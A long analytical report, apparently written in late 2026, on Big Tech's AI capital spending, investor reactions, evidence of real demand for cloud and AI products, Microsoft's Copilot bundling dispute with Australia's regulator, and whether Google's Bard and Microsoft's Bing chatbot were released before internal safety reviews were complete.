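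Amazon reported that its cash from operations grew by 33% in the year to June 2026, to $161.4 billion, so its existing business was not shrinking. But its net purchases of property and equipment rose by $66.1 billion, more than the roughly $40 billion increase in cash from operations.

The companies have turned to investors and lenders for the difference. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Meta borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter, according to Meta (2026). It bought back no shares in the first half of the year, after buying back $22.9 billion in the same period of 2025. Its long-term debt almost tripled in 18 months, from $28.8 billion to $83.7 billion. Meta still held $90.3 billion in cash and securities, so it was not short of money.

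Selling shares to pay for data centres gives the stock market a more direct influence on spending. A company that uses its own cash can ignore its share price if its managers are willing to, but one that sells shares has to issue more of them when the price falls. At $400 a share, near Alphabet's price earlier in 2026, raising $84.8 billion would take about 212 million new shares. At $283.82, where the shares closed on 29 October, it would take 299 million. A lower share price should therefore discourage spending at a company that relies on selling shares, even if its managers do not care what investors think of them.

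### What investors objected to

Wittenstein and Vlastelica write that for years investors had a "tacit agreement" with the large technology companies. The companies could spend lavishly on AI, and their shares would do well as long as revenue was rising. One fund manager told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that investors had gone from wanting as much capital spending as possible to wanting as little as possible.

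Investors have not always welcomed large technology companies' spending plans. Meta's shares fell in October 2025 when it set out its plans, although Newsday reported that analysts were less worried than shareholders. In February 2026, Alphabet forecast capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, and its shares dropped 7% within minutes, according to *Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026).

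The companies also plan to spend more than investors had expected. In October 2025, analysts forecast that Meta's 2026 capex would be $97 billion, but Meta now plans at least $135 billion. Before Alphabet's July results, analysts expected it to spend $187.8 billion in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Alphabet then raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. If managers were spending more because investors wanted them to, the companies' shares should have risen on this news.

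Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% on 23 July, just after the company reported its first negative free cash flow since listing in 2004. The rest of the results gave investors little reason to sell, since revenue beat forecasts and cloud revenue rose 82%. Investors were also nervous that week about new Chinese AI models (Roytburg, 2026, *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it's never done*), but most of the fall was probably a reaction to Alphabet's spending and cash flow.

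The fall wiped out roughly $300 billion of market value, about 20 times the $15 billion that Alphabet had added to its 2026 spending plan. Investors were presumably reconsidering many years of spending, because management had also warned that capex would be significantly higher in 2027. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the market was overreacting. He objected instead to the earlier share price of nearly $400, which he thought made sense only if Alphabet would be the sole winner in AI.

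Alphabet's shares fell further in October, but spending explains less of that fall. The shares lost 12.64% on 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Quarterly capital spending had reached a record $51.4 billion, but Alphabet had not changed its plan for the year. The main surprise was in Search, where revenue growth slowed to 12% when analysts had expected 15%.

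Alphabet also missed the overall forecasts. Revenue was only 0.3% below forecast, but earnings were $2.12 a share, compared with a forecast of about $3.01. A paper loss on investments accounted for 55 cents of the earnings gap.

Analysts disagreed about which of these mattered. Luke Lango, an independent analyst quoted by Gerut, thought investors were punishing Alphabet for paying for AI with shareholders' money. David Wagner, a fund manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, pointed to the fear that AI was eating into Google's search business.

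The size of the loss favours Wagner's explanation. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value, ten times its capex for the quarter and about as much as it is expected to spend in 2026 and 2027 combined. The spending alone would justify such a fall only if investors had decided that two years of investment would be worthless. A small drop in expected growth would also justify it. The example company at the start, worth $333 billion at 6% growth, would lose the same 12.6% of its value if expected growth fell to just under 5.6%.

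The other companies' results that month show how hard it is to isolate the effect of spending. The price changes for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are from trading just after the results.

| Company | Share price | Results against forecasts | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −12.6% | Missed on revenue and earnings | $51.4 billion in the quarter; 2026 plan unchanged |
| Amazon | About −7% | Missed on revenue and earnings | 2026 plan unchanged |
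| Microsoft | About +4% | Beat on revenue and earnings | $45.2 billion, less than analysts expected |
| Meta | Over +5% | Beat on revenue; a legal charge cut profit | $34.9 billion, against $41 billion expected |

Microsoft and Meta reported better results than forecast and spent less than forecast, and either of these could explain why their shares rose. The rise in Meta's shares does suggest that investors had not turned against all AI spending. Its free cash flow had just turned negative and it had raised the low end of its spending range, but its revenue was up 26%.

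### What the companies did next

Amazon repeated its plan to spend about $220 billion in 2026 (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet also kept its plan, and four days after the October fall it was selling €6 billion of bonds (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Alphabet Launches EUR6 Bln Bond Sale Amid AI Spending Concerns*).

Alphabet then announced three large projects. *15-Milliarden-Hammer* (2026), a German markets article, reports a $15 billion investment in Malaysia. *谷歌170亿美元加码数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that Alphabet announced $17 billion for a data centre in Wyoming in November and another $17 billion for one in Georgia on 2 December. Alphabet's shares came under pressure again that day, according to dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026). These projects take years and may already have been planned, so they don't prove that Alphabet raised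 its spending. But a company trying to calm investors would have had good reason not to publicise them.

Meta twice raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast after investors turned against such spending. In January Meta (2026) had forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. By July the range was $130 billion to $145 billion, and in October Meta raised the low end to $135 billion, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, so to reach even $135 billion it would have to spend $49 billion in the last three months of the year, 40% more than in the previous three.

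Microsoft is the only one of the four that might have held back spending. In October its finance chief, Amy Hood, put capex for 2026 at about $170 billion. In July, analysts had expected more than $190 billion. Hood said that other companies' late deliveries of computing capacity had lowered spending in the latest quarter, and that demand still exceeded supply.

Delays are a more likely explanation than cost-cutting, because Microsoft expected to spend over $50 billion in the last quarter of the year, up from $45.2 billion. The $190 billion was also the analysts' figure, so falling short of it did not necessarily mean that Microsoft had cut its own plan. But a company that wanted to spend less without admitting that demand was weak could also blame late deliveries. If Microsoft spends the missing $20 billion in 2027, on top of what it would otherwise have spent, delays were the cause.

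None of the four companies had clearly cut its AI spending by early December, which is evidence against the idea that managers promptly adjust spending to suit investors. After share prices fell, managers also needed less growth to justify them. By late July Microsoft traded at 19 times expected profits, compared with an average of 27 over the previous decade, and Meta traded at 14 times, compared with an average of 20. Meta's executives still had a strong incentive to take risks because their new options pay out only if the share price rises far above its current level.

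The test may also have come too early. Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds in 2022, and its capex fell by 12% in 2023. Amazon cut its capex by 17% that year, after overexpanding its warehouses during the pandemic. These cuts took about a year to show up in the yearly figures, but fewer than five months passed between Alphabet's July fall and early December 2026. In Aghion and Stein's model, a company catering to investors also changes course late and suddenly. The companies' plans for 2027 will therefore be better evidence than their actions in the autumn.

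### Why spending continued

Contracts explain part of the delay. Alphabet reported more than $800 billion in purchase commitments and other obligations in its July filing, according to Roytburg. That is four times its planned capex for 2026, although not all of it is for data centres. About $51 billion is for backstops, which are promises to pay for other companies' data centres if those companies can't. Alphabet could not cancel most of its obligations without heavy costs, even if investors disliked the spending.

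Some of these contracts may themselves result from catering, since companies signed many of them while investors were still rewarding growth in AI. But old contracts don't explain why companies sign new ones. Alphabet was free not to announce the Georgia project, or at least to delay it.

Founders' voting control gives Meta and Alphabet more freedom to ignore investors. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half of them at Alphabet. Amazon and Microsoft have ordinary share structures and chief executives who are not founders. Meta and Alphabet also plan the largest percentage increases in spending, as expected if voting control matters. At the midpoint of each company's range, planned capex for 2026 is higher than in 2025 by 119% at Alphabet, 94% at Meta, 71% at Amazon and 44% at Microsoft.

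Four companies are too few to settle the question, and Amazon and Microsoft started from higher levels. Voting control also does not make a founder indifferent to the share price. Zuckerberg had just as much control over Meta in 2023, when he cut spending. That control lets him decide how long to put up with angry shareholders.

Meta is looking for more money while protecting Zuckerberg's voting control. In October it announced a new class of non-voting shares, called Class C. Existing shareholders will receive one for every share they own, and Meta can later sell more to pay for AI without reducing his share of the votes. Google created non-voting shares in a similar way in 2014.

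Meta warned in a filing that Zuckerberg's voting power could fall to about 53% or lower if he had to sell shares to pay a proposed California tax on billionaires, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). The new Class C shares would also let him sell stock without losing votes. Other shareholders would then provide more of the money for AI without gaining any more power to stop the spending.

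The explanation that companies spend on AI because they fear losing their core business fits Alphabet best. If AI is replacing web search, slower growth in Search gives investors a reason to sell and managers a reason to spend more. That would explain why Alphabet's spending and its share price moved in opposite directions in October. Ruth Porat, now Alphabet's president, argued that month that a company has to invest early because "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

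*Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. Computing power largely determines how capable a company's AI models are and how quickly it can offer them, so a company that pauses spending to please investors may fall behind its rivals. The argument applies to all four companies and their younger competitors. But it doesn't set an upper limit on sensible spending, because a company that accepts the argument could use it to justify almost any budget.

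The simplest explanation for AI spending at Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet is that customers are waiting for capacity. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% in the third quarter, and Google Cloud's more than doubled. Alphabet's profit margin on cloud computing rose to 36.2%, which suggests that it was not cutting prices to fill unwanted data centres. Alphabet was also paying a high price to rent extra capacity from other companies.

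Present demand does not guarantee a return on the capacity companies are building for 2027 and later. Luria estimated that Alphabet would earn $15 billion to $20 billion in 2026 directly from its computing investment. That is a promising start for a business growing this fast, but at most a tenth of the year's capital spending. Investors could accept that customers are queuing today and still reasonably doubt that $300 billion of spending in 2027 will pay off.

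Zuckerberg's conviction about AI and his control of the votes explain Meta's spending better than current demand does. Meta has no comparable cloud business and few outside customers waiting to use its computers. It does use AI to choose and target ads, and in the second quarter it showed 14% more ads at prices 12% higher than a year earlier. But its costs grew by 55% and its operating profit fell by 8% over the same period.

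### Caballero's model of a self-supporting boom

Share prices can also drive investment without catering, waste or irrationality. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, by Massachusetts Institute of Technology economist Caballero (2026), models a whole economy in which high share prices lead to the investment that later justifies them.

The return on capital is what an extra dollar of machinery or buildings earns. It normally falls as companies add more, because there are only so many workers to use the new machines. In the model, AI can do some of the workers' tasks, so adding AI is like adding workers and keeps the other machines productive. Over a certain range, companies can therefore keep investing without lowering their returns. Beyond that range, AI has taken over as many tasks as it can, and returns start to fall again.

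The profits go to people who own capital. Caballero assumes that they save a larger part of their wealth as they grow richer. With more savings to invest, they accept a lower yearly return, which supports higher share prices. The example company growing at 3% is worth $167 billion if investors require a 9% return, but $200 billion if they require 8%.

Share prices affect investment through a ratio called q, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. (This is a different q from the market size in Aghion and Stein's model.) When q is high, a company can spend a dollar on new equipment and see its market value rise by more than a dollar. In Caballero's equation:

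yearly growth of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ

Here ψ is how strongly investment responds to share prices, ln is the natural logarithm, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If ψ is 0.4 and δ is 8%, the stock of capital grows by about 8% a year when q is 1.5, holds steady at 1.22 because new investment only replaces what wears out, and shrinks by about 4% a year at 1.1.

The economy can then settle at either of two levels. At the lower one, companies have little capital and do not use AI, and investors require a high return. At the higher one, companies use AI as fully as they can, and investors are richer and accept a lower return. The economy can't move gradually from the lower level to the higher one. Investors first have to become optimistic enough to push share prices up, and prices have to stay high until companies have built enough capital. Wages stall while companies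 deploy AI, and workers end up with a permanently smaller share of income.

If investors lose confidence halfway, q falls, companies stop investing and the economy returns to the lower level. The investors' pessimism then proves correct, even if the technology was as good as they had thought. Caballero therefore argues that AI share prices could be both justified and fragile.

The model works only if expanding is moderately difficult. If companies could build data centres instantly, competition would keep the market value of capital (q) close to its replacement cost, and prices would be too low to drive the boom. If building were extremely costly, prices would have to be implausibly high to drive it. Caballero calls this a "possibility argument" and does not claim that today's share prices are fully rational.

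Even so, Caballero's model weakens a common argument for catering. High share prices and very fast investment do not by themselves show that managers are spending to please investors, because both could occur when managers invest only where they expect a profit. In Aghion and Stein's model, managers give up profit to protect the share price, whereas in Caballero's, the high share price makes investment profitable. But Caballero's model does not cover whether a particular company is overspending or how carefully it tests its products.

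The events of 2026 do not fully test this model either. It predicts that investment will slow when share prices fall, but the prediction depends on the value investors put on new AI capital, which nobody can observe separately from the value of Google Search or Instagram. Investors also had not abandoned AI as a whole. An index of chipmakers' shares doubled in the first half of 2026 before losing 17% in July, and Alphabet was still worth about $3.5 trillion after its October fall.

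Lenders may give an earlier warning than shareholders. Subhani reports that worries about AI spending were pushing up borrowing costs by November. *Wackelt der KI-Boom?* (2026), another German markets article, reports that weak demand shrank a bond deal linked to Alphabet around the start of December. If outside money became scarce, companies might have to cut spending even with customers still waiting for capacity. The founders of Meta and Alphabet could not use their votes to prevent that.

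## Is AI being deployed ahead of demand?

Companies are deploying AI ahead of demand in some products but not in cloud computing, at least for now. Businesses have been ordering cloud computing capacity from Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon faster than the three can supply it, although a large part of the orders comes from a few AI developers. Microsoft and Google also add AI features to office software, search engines and operating systems that people already use. These features have reached far more people than have chosen to pay for them.

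### Orders for computing capacity

Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103% in the third quarter of 2026 and Azure's by 48%, and Amy Hood said Microsoft still had more demand than supply, as Chittum reported. Order backlogs support her claim. Microsoft's commercial backlog reached $677 billion at the end of September, up 73% in a year, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Google Cloud's had probably passed $500 billion, since *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026) gives a figure of 3.7 trillion, presumably in yuan.

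Some of Google's growth came from selling computers instead of renting them out. Complete systems built around TPUs, Google's own AI chips, were "a meaningful contributor" to that growth, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. A rented system brings in revenue for years, but a sale usually brings in most of it at once, so Google will need new buyers to keep system sales growing. The rest of the business is fairly broad. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said it had 18 product lines that each earned more than $1 billion a year.

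Hood's statement also applies only at current prices. OpenAI has been losing money, so its investors pay part of the cost of serving its users. If AI developers charged enough to cover their costs, they would probably sell less and need less capacity.

Cloud companies also use their own data centres. When Google adds an AI answer to a search, or Microsoft adds its AI assistant, Copilot, to a program, the company uses capacity it could have rented out. Some of the shortage may therefore come from features that users never asked for.

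### Dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic

In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. The total had more than doubled in a year, but the part from other customers had grown by 28%.

Microsoft's backlog grew by about $285 billion over the year to September 2026, and two contracts together are nearly that large. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion the following month. The comparison is rough because Microsoft has since delivered some of these services and signed other customers. Still, its backlog would have grown much more slowly without these two companies.

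OpenAI also matters to Microsoft's current sales. It paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). Microsoft does not publish Azure's quarterly revenue, but its yearly revenue and growth rates suggest about $35 billion. If all of OpenAI's payments were for Azure, they made up between a quarter and a third of that revenue. If OpenAI paid $4 billion a year earlier, when Azure's revenue was about $24 billion, then the rest of Azure grew from $20 billion to about $25 billion. That is growth of about 25%, compared with 48% for Azure as a whole, though still rapid for such a large business.

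In October, Nadella criticised growth that depends on a few large buyers. He contrasted Microsoft's many business customers with having "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you", which he said was "not a business, as far as I'm concerned". Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, read the remark as a criticism of other cloud companies, but it also applies to a good part of Microsoft's own backlog.

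### Cloud companies that finance their customers

Cloud companies have invested in the AI developers that buy their capacity. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. *Why AI Is Not a Bubble*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2025), cites a comparison by the investor and writer Azeem Azhar with the telecoms boom of the 1990s. The equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent billions of dollars to new network operators, which spent the money on the lenders' equipment. The makers recorded the sales immediately and investors applauded the growth, but the operators later defaulted.

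The accounting is similar when a cloud company buys shares instead of making a loan. Suppose it invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on renting the cloud company's computers. If the computing costs $6 billion to provide, the cloud company reports $10 billion in revenue and $4 billion in profit. In practice it has traded computing that cost $6 billion for shares, and it gains only if the shares turn out to be worth more than that. The revenue reflects the cloud company's belief in the developer and is not evidence that anyone wants to buy the developer's products.

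This objection has weakened for Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by 2025, enough to cover only about four months of OpenAI's payments at the latest rate. Most of the money must now come from OpenAI's customers and other investors.

It is harder to tell how much of OpenAI's spending is funded by customers and how much by investors. OpenAI pays Microsoft $10 billion a quarter, which over a year is about three times OpenAI's entire revenue for 2025. Unless its revenue has at least tripled since then, investors are still funding part of its spending. Azhar estimated that in 2025 companies spent about $400 billion on AI data centres, while AI brought in about $60 billion in revenue. He put the ratio of spending to revenue at more than six, compared with about four in the telecoms boom and two for American railways in the 1870s. These ratios are high in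 any rapid expansion because they compare spending on equipment that lasts several years with a single year's revenue, but AI's was higher than those of the telecoms and railway booms, which both ended in crashes.

End users have since paid much more. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its revenue had reached a yearly rate of $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Much of that came from businesses that could have bought a competitor's product instead. This revenue is some of the best evidence of demand in the industry, and neither bundling nor default settings can explain it.

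The orders for capacity therefore fit the real-demand explanation reasonably well. Growth pressure could still affect which orders a cloud company accepts. A large contract raises the backlog at once, while a default would come years later, so managers who care about the current share price have a reason to accept a customer that may never be able to pay. OpenAI had $281 billion in outstanding orders with Microsoft at the end of 2025, which would take about seven years to pay off at its latest rate of payment.

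### Who pays for Copilot and Gemini

Microsoft sells businesses an AI assistant for office work, Microsoft 365 Copilot, as an add-on to their existing subscriptions. In July 2026 Nadella said it had over 30 million paid seats, meaning licences for individual employees, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pct* (2026). The number had doubled from the 15 million Microsoft reported in January. But businesses pay for more than 450 million Microsoft 365 seats, so only about one in 15 had Copilot.

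At the original list price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in about $11 billion a year. The real figure is probably lower, because large customers negotiate discounts and small businesses pay less. Microsoft therefore appears to earn more than three times as much from OpenAI as from all its Copilot seats. Investors have wanted proof that Copilot generates "solid revenue" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). So far, Copilot has been a growing but fairly small business by Microsoft's standards.

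A paid seat shows that an employer wanted Copilot enough to buy it, or at least to try it, but not that the employee uses it. Microsoft gave no new user numbers in October, but said that daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. This is difficult to interpret without a starting figure, because a fivefold rise could take daily use from 2% of licence holders to 10%, or from 15% to 75%.

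Seats are also becoming a less reliable measure of demand for Copilot itself. Microsoft now sells a more expensive licence, E7, that combines Copilot with security software and tools for managing AI agents. Hood said E7 had millions of paid seats, but some of these customers may mainly want the security software.

Google's figures are harder to compare. In January 2025 it stopped selling its AI model Gemini as an add-on to Google Workspace, its office software for businesses, and included it in the standard plans at a higher price. The add-on had cost about $20 a month, while the price of a typical plan rose by about $2. Many businesses that would not have paid $20 for Gemini now have it, and Workspace revenue no longer shows how many would pay for it separately.

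The figures below are the latest that Microsoft and Google are known to have published for each product. Google's are older than those for Copilot.

| Product | Reach or sales | How people get it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Over 30 million paid seats (July 2026) | Employers buy it, alone or in a larger licence |
| Gemini Enterprise | Over 8 million paid seats (February 2026) | Employers buy it |
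| Gemini app | Over 750 million users a month (February 2026) | People open it, usually without paying |
| Google's AI Overviews | Over 2 billion users a month (July 2025) | Google shows it above search results |

The paid seats show demand from employers, and the Gemini app's users show that people want a free assistant, although Google installs it on many phones. The AI Overviews figure measures exposure, since a person who searches for a train time and scrolls past the AI answer still counts as a user.

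### How bundling turns subscribers into AI customers

Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, which include Word, Excel and online storage, and raised the price of both plans. When subscriptions renewed automatically, Microsoft charged the new price unless the subscriber took action.

In Australia, Microsoft raised the yearly price of its Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and of its Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Subscribers could keep their old features at the old price by switching to a "Classic" plan without Copilot. But the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's consumer regulator, alleges that Microsoft did not mention Classic in its blog post or its two emails about the change. Subscribers saw the plan only if they went to their account settings, selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next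 page.

The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* describes one subscriber who bought a Personal plan for A$109 in April 2024. In January 2025 Microsoft emailed the subscriber to say that it was adding AI features and that the next payment would be A$159. On 13 April it emailed again to say it would charge that amount unless the subscriber cancelled. The plan renewed on 19 April, and the subscriber did not know that the Classic plan existed.

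Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people pay A$109 a year, and 200 of them would pay A$50 more for Copilot if Microsoft offered it separately. Selling it that way would earn Microsoft an extra A$10,000. If Microsoft instead bundles Copilot and raises the price by A$50, 50 people might cancel, 100 might find the Classic plan and switch to it, and 850 might stay. Microsoft would then earn A$42,500 from the higher price and lose A$5,450 from the cancellations, for a gain of A$37,050. It could also report that 850 subscribers have Copilot, although only 200 would have bought it. Subscribers who never open Copilot would be the most profitable, because they pay for it without adding computing costs.

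Bundling can be reasonable because people often don't know whether a new feature is useful until they try it, and many would never buy it separately to find out. Microsoft also presented the price rise as payment for a decade of improvements, not just for Copilot. This defence is much weaker if the company doesn't tell customers that they can decline.

The ACCC sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million Australians and deliberately concealed the Classic plans. The following week, Microsoft said in a statement that "in hindsight, we could have been clearer" (quoted in iTnews, *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*). It also emailed subscribers about the cheaper plans and offered refunds to eligible subscribers who switched.

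The regulator continued with the case and Microsoft filed a defence, according to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks. One issue is when a seller's silence about an option misleads customers. In July 2026 the case was still active and the court had not decided whether Microsoft broke the law, according to Sinha's *Is consumer law becoming the ACCC's tool of choice against Big Tech?* (2026).

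Other regulators have disagreed about whether to investigate. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation in July 2026. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Personal plan in the UK costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it, and that Microsoft has stopped offering Classic plans to new customers. Italy's competition authority began a similar inquiry in June, according to The Munich Eye's *Italian Competition Authority Investigates Microsoft 365 Price Transparency*. But New Zealand's Commerce Commission declined to investigate the same practice after a consumer group complained, according to Gelling (2025), in *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*.

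Microsoft's refund offer was also a rare test of demand, because Microsoft told subscribers about both plans and let them choose. If most kept Copilot at the higher price, that would support Microsoft's claim that people value the feature, although some would have stayed only because they ignored the email. Microsoft knows how many switched to Classic, and the court case may eventually make that number public.

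Until then, revenue from these plans is weak evidence of demand for AI. Microsoft's cloud revenue from household subscriptions grew by 17% in the third quarter of 2026, but higher prices can raise that figure even if subscribers don't use Copilot.

Microsoft is extending default charges to small businesses. From 1 December 2026, companies with up to 300 Copilot Business seats will pay for extra use of certain AI services unless someone turns this off. Millward reports that the default limit is 4,000 credits per user each month. At Microsoft's original pay-as-you-go price of one cent a credit, that would be up to $40 per user each month on top of the licence. The charge depends on use, so it is better evidence of demand than a bundled price rise, but a business that overlooks the setting may pay for work it would not have approved.

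Bundling suits a mature company under pressure to grow because it raises revenue from existing customers. Nadella told analysts in October that charging for both seats and usage expands Microsoft's market and raises its average revenue per user.

However, private companies also bundle AI features into existing subscriptions and charge more. In 2024 the design software company Canva, which had no publicly traded shares, sharply raised the price of its team plan, citing new AI features. Having many existing subscribers may matter more than having public shareholders. Growth pressure gives a company another reason to bundle, but the extra profit would be a sufficient reason without it.

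### Fewer Copilot buttons in Windows

Microsoft has begun to remove some of the AI it added. In March 2026, after users complained about the quality of Windows, it said it would cut unnecessary ways of opening Copilot, starting with those in Notepad, Photos, Widgets and the Snipping Tool.

This is fairly good evidence that Microsoft had put Copilot in places where few people wanted it, because the company can see how often people press each button and had good reason to keep the popular ones. It also counts against Doctorow's claim that companies add AI buttons so they can tell Wall Street that people are using AI, since a company that wanted the highest possible usage figure would have kept all of them. But Microsoft may have taken the complaints more seriously because unhappy users threatened Windows sales, and it continued to promote Copilot elsewhere.

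Opt-out rates would be more informative, but neither Microsoft nor Google regularly publishes them. Even if they did, a low rate would be weaker evidence of demand where the switch is hard to find, and turning a feature off is a clearer sign of preference than leaving it on.

### Surveys of businesses

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI. Fewer than 4% said they did in autumn 2023, and about 10% two years later. The bureau then broadened its question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The figure rose to about 18% around the start of 2026, but much of that jump reflects the new wording rather than increased adoption.

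Other surveys give much higher numbers. The consulting firm McKinsey found in 2025 that 88% of respondents' organisations used AI in at least one function. Its respondents came disproportionately from large companies, and people whose organisations use AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The Census survey counts every business equally, so a shop with five employees has the same weight as a bank with 50,000. Cloud computing can therefore grow very rapidly while the typical business adopts AI slowly, because a few thousand large buyers and a handful of AI developers can use the capacity of many data centres.

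Neither survey measures how much a business uses AI or whether the AI pays for itself. Gallup's surveys of US employees come closer to measuring use. At the end of 2025, about 12% said they used AI at work every day, while nearly half said they never did. Payment records don't rely on self-reporting. Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for businesses, found in autumn 2025 that more than two-fifths of its customers were paying for AI products. That share overstates adoption across the whole economy, because Ramp's customers are more technologically minded than most businesses. But most of the purchases were separate ones from companies such as OpenAI, and the businesses could easily have done without them.

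## Did Google and Microsoft release AI products before they were ready?

The clearest cases of early release at the two companies are Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023 after its own reviewers had judged it unready, and Microsoft tested an early version of the Bing chatbot on users in India before a joint safety board had reviewed it. In 2024 Microsoft also withdrew Recall, a Windows feature with serious security flaws, five days before its planned release. Google's AI search answers embarrassed the company that spring, but there is less evidence that it skipped its own checks. Competitive pressure explains most of these launches better than investor pressure does, although the two are hard to separate at Google in early 2023.

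### Google's caution before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot long before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but did not let the public try it until August 2022, and then only in a few tightly limited demonstrations. Two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had pressed for a wider release. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives refused because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

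At a Google staff meeting in December 2022, employees said they feared the company was losing its lead. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, replied that wrong answers carried much more "reputational risk" for Google than for a start-up, so it was moving "more conservatively", according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot.

Google also had a commercial reason to wait, known as Arrow's replacement effect, because a chatbot would have replaced some of its search advertising income. ChatGPT largely removed that reason, since people could now get a chatbot's answers elsewhere, but the safety reasons were as strong as before. If safety had been the main obstacle, Google would likely have kept roughly the same standards and worked faster to meet them.

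### The code red and Bard

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022. Pichai reassigned teams across the company to work on AI products, aiming for a conference in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reports that Alphabet also asked its founders for help. In January 2023, The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and create a "green lane" for quicker reviews.

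The fullest account of what happened to those reviews is a Bloomberg investigation, which Insurance Journal republished as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Bloomberg's reporters spoke to 18 current and former workers and read internal documents. Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for the public, and required 100% in some, such as child safety. In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the company's responsible innovation group that other categories might not need such high scores. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai suggested that 80% or 85%, rather than 99%, might be enough for a launch.

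Judged on safety readiness, a company that lowers its standard so that a product can pass is moving too fast. But lowering the standard was a suggestion at a meeting, and Google has not published Bard's scores.

Pichai told investors on 2 February that people would soon be able to use LaMDA directly. Four days later he announced Bard, a chatbot based on it. Google's advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which astronomers had taken with another telescope in 2004. On 8 February Alphabet's shares fell almost 8%, a loss of about $100 billion. The error was too minor to explain a loss that large, so investors were probably reacting to the impression that Google had fallen behind Microsoft.

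Google's staff had found worse faults. One employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third found that its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking the company not to launch Bard, and many agreed that its answers were contradictory or plainly wrong.

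The following month, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. According to Insurance Journal, people familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled the reviewers. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March, with a waiting list.

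The two accounts differ over who made the decision, but in both, reviewers raised serious risks and more senior people went ahead. That doesn't prove the launch was a mistake. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Former product manager Gaurav Nemade welcomed the change of pace, and before the code red some engineers had struggled even to get access to Google's best models. The reviewers also already had little formal power. Two employees said that product ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except those for Google Cloud and for sensitive subjects such as children and biometrics.

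The employees blamed competition with OpenAI and Microsoft. Growth pressure alone cannot explain the sudden change, since Alphabet was already under it while Google was holding LaMDA back. But that pressure was also rising, as Alphabet's revenue grew by only 1% in the last quarter of 2022, compared with 41% in 2021 as a whole. In January 2023 the company cut about 12,000 jobs, including at least three on the responsible AI team, one of them the head of governance and programs. Managers had reason to hurry both because a chatbot threatened Search and because Search had almost stopped growing.

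### Bing's chatbot and the test in India

Microsoft says that in 2021 it and OpenAI set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board, which would review Microsoft's most powerful models before their first release. The two companies expected to need a full review of this kind well before any law required one.

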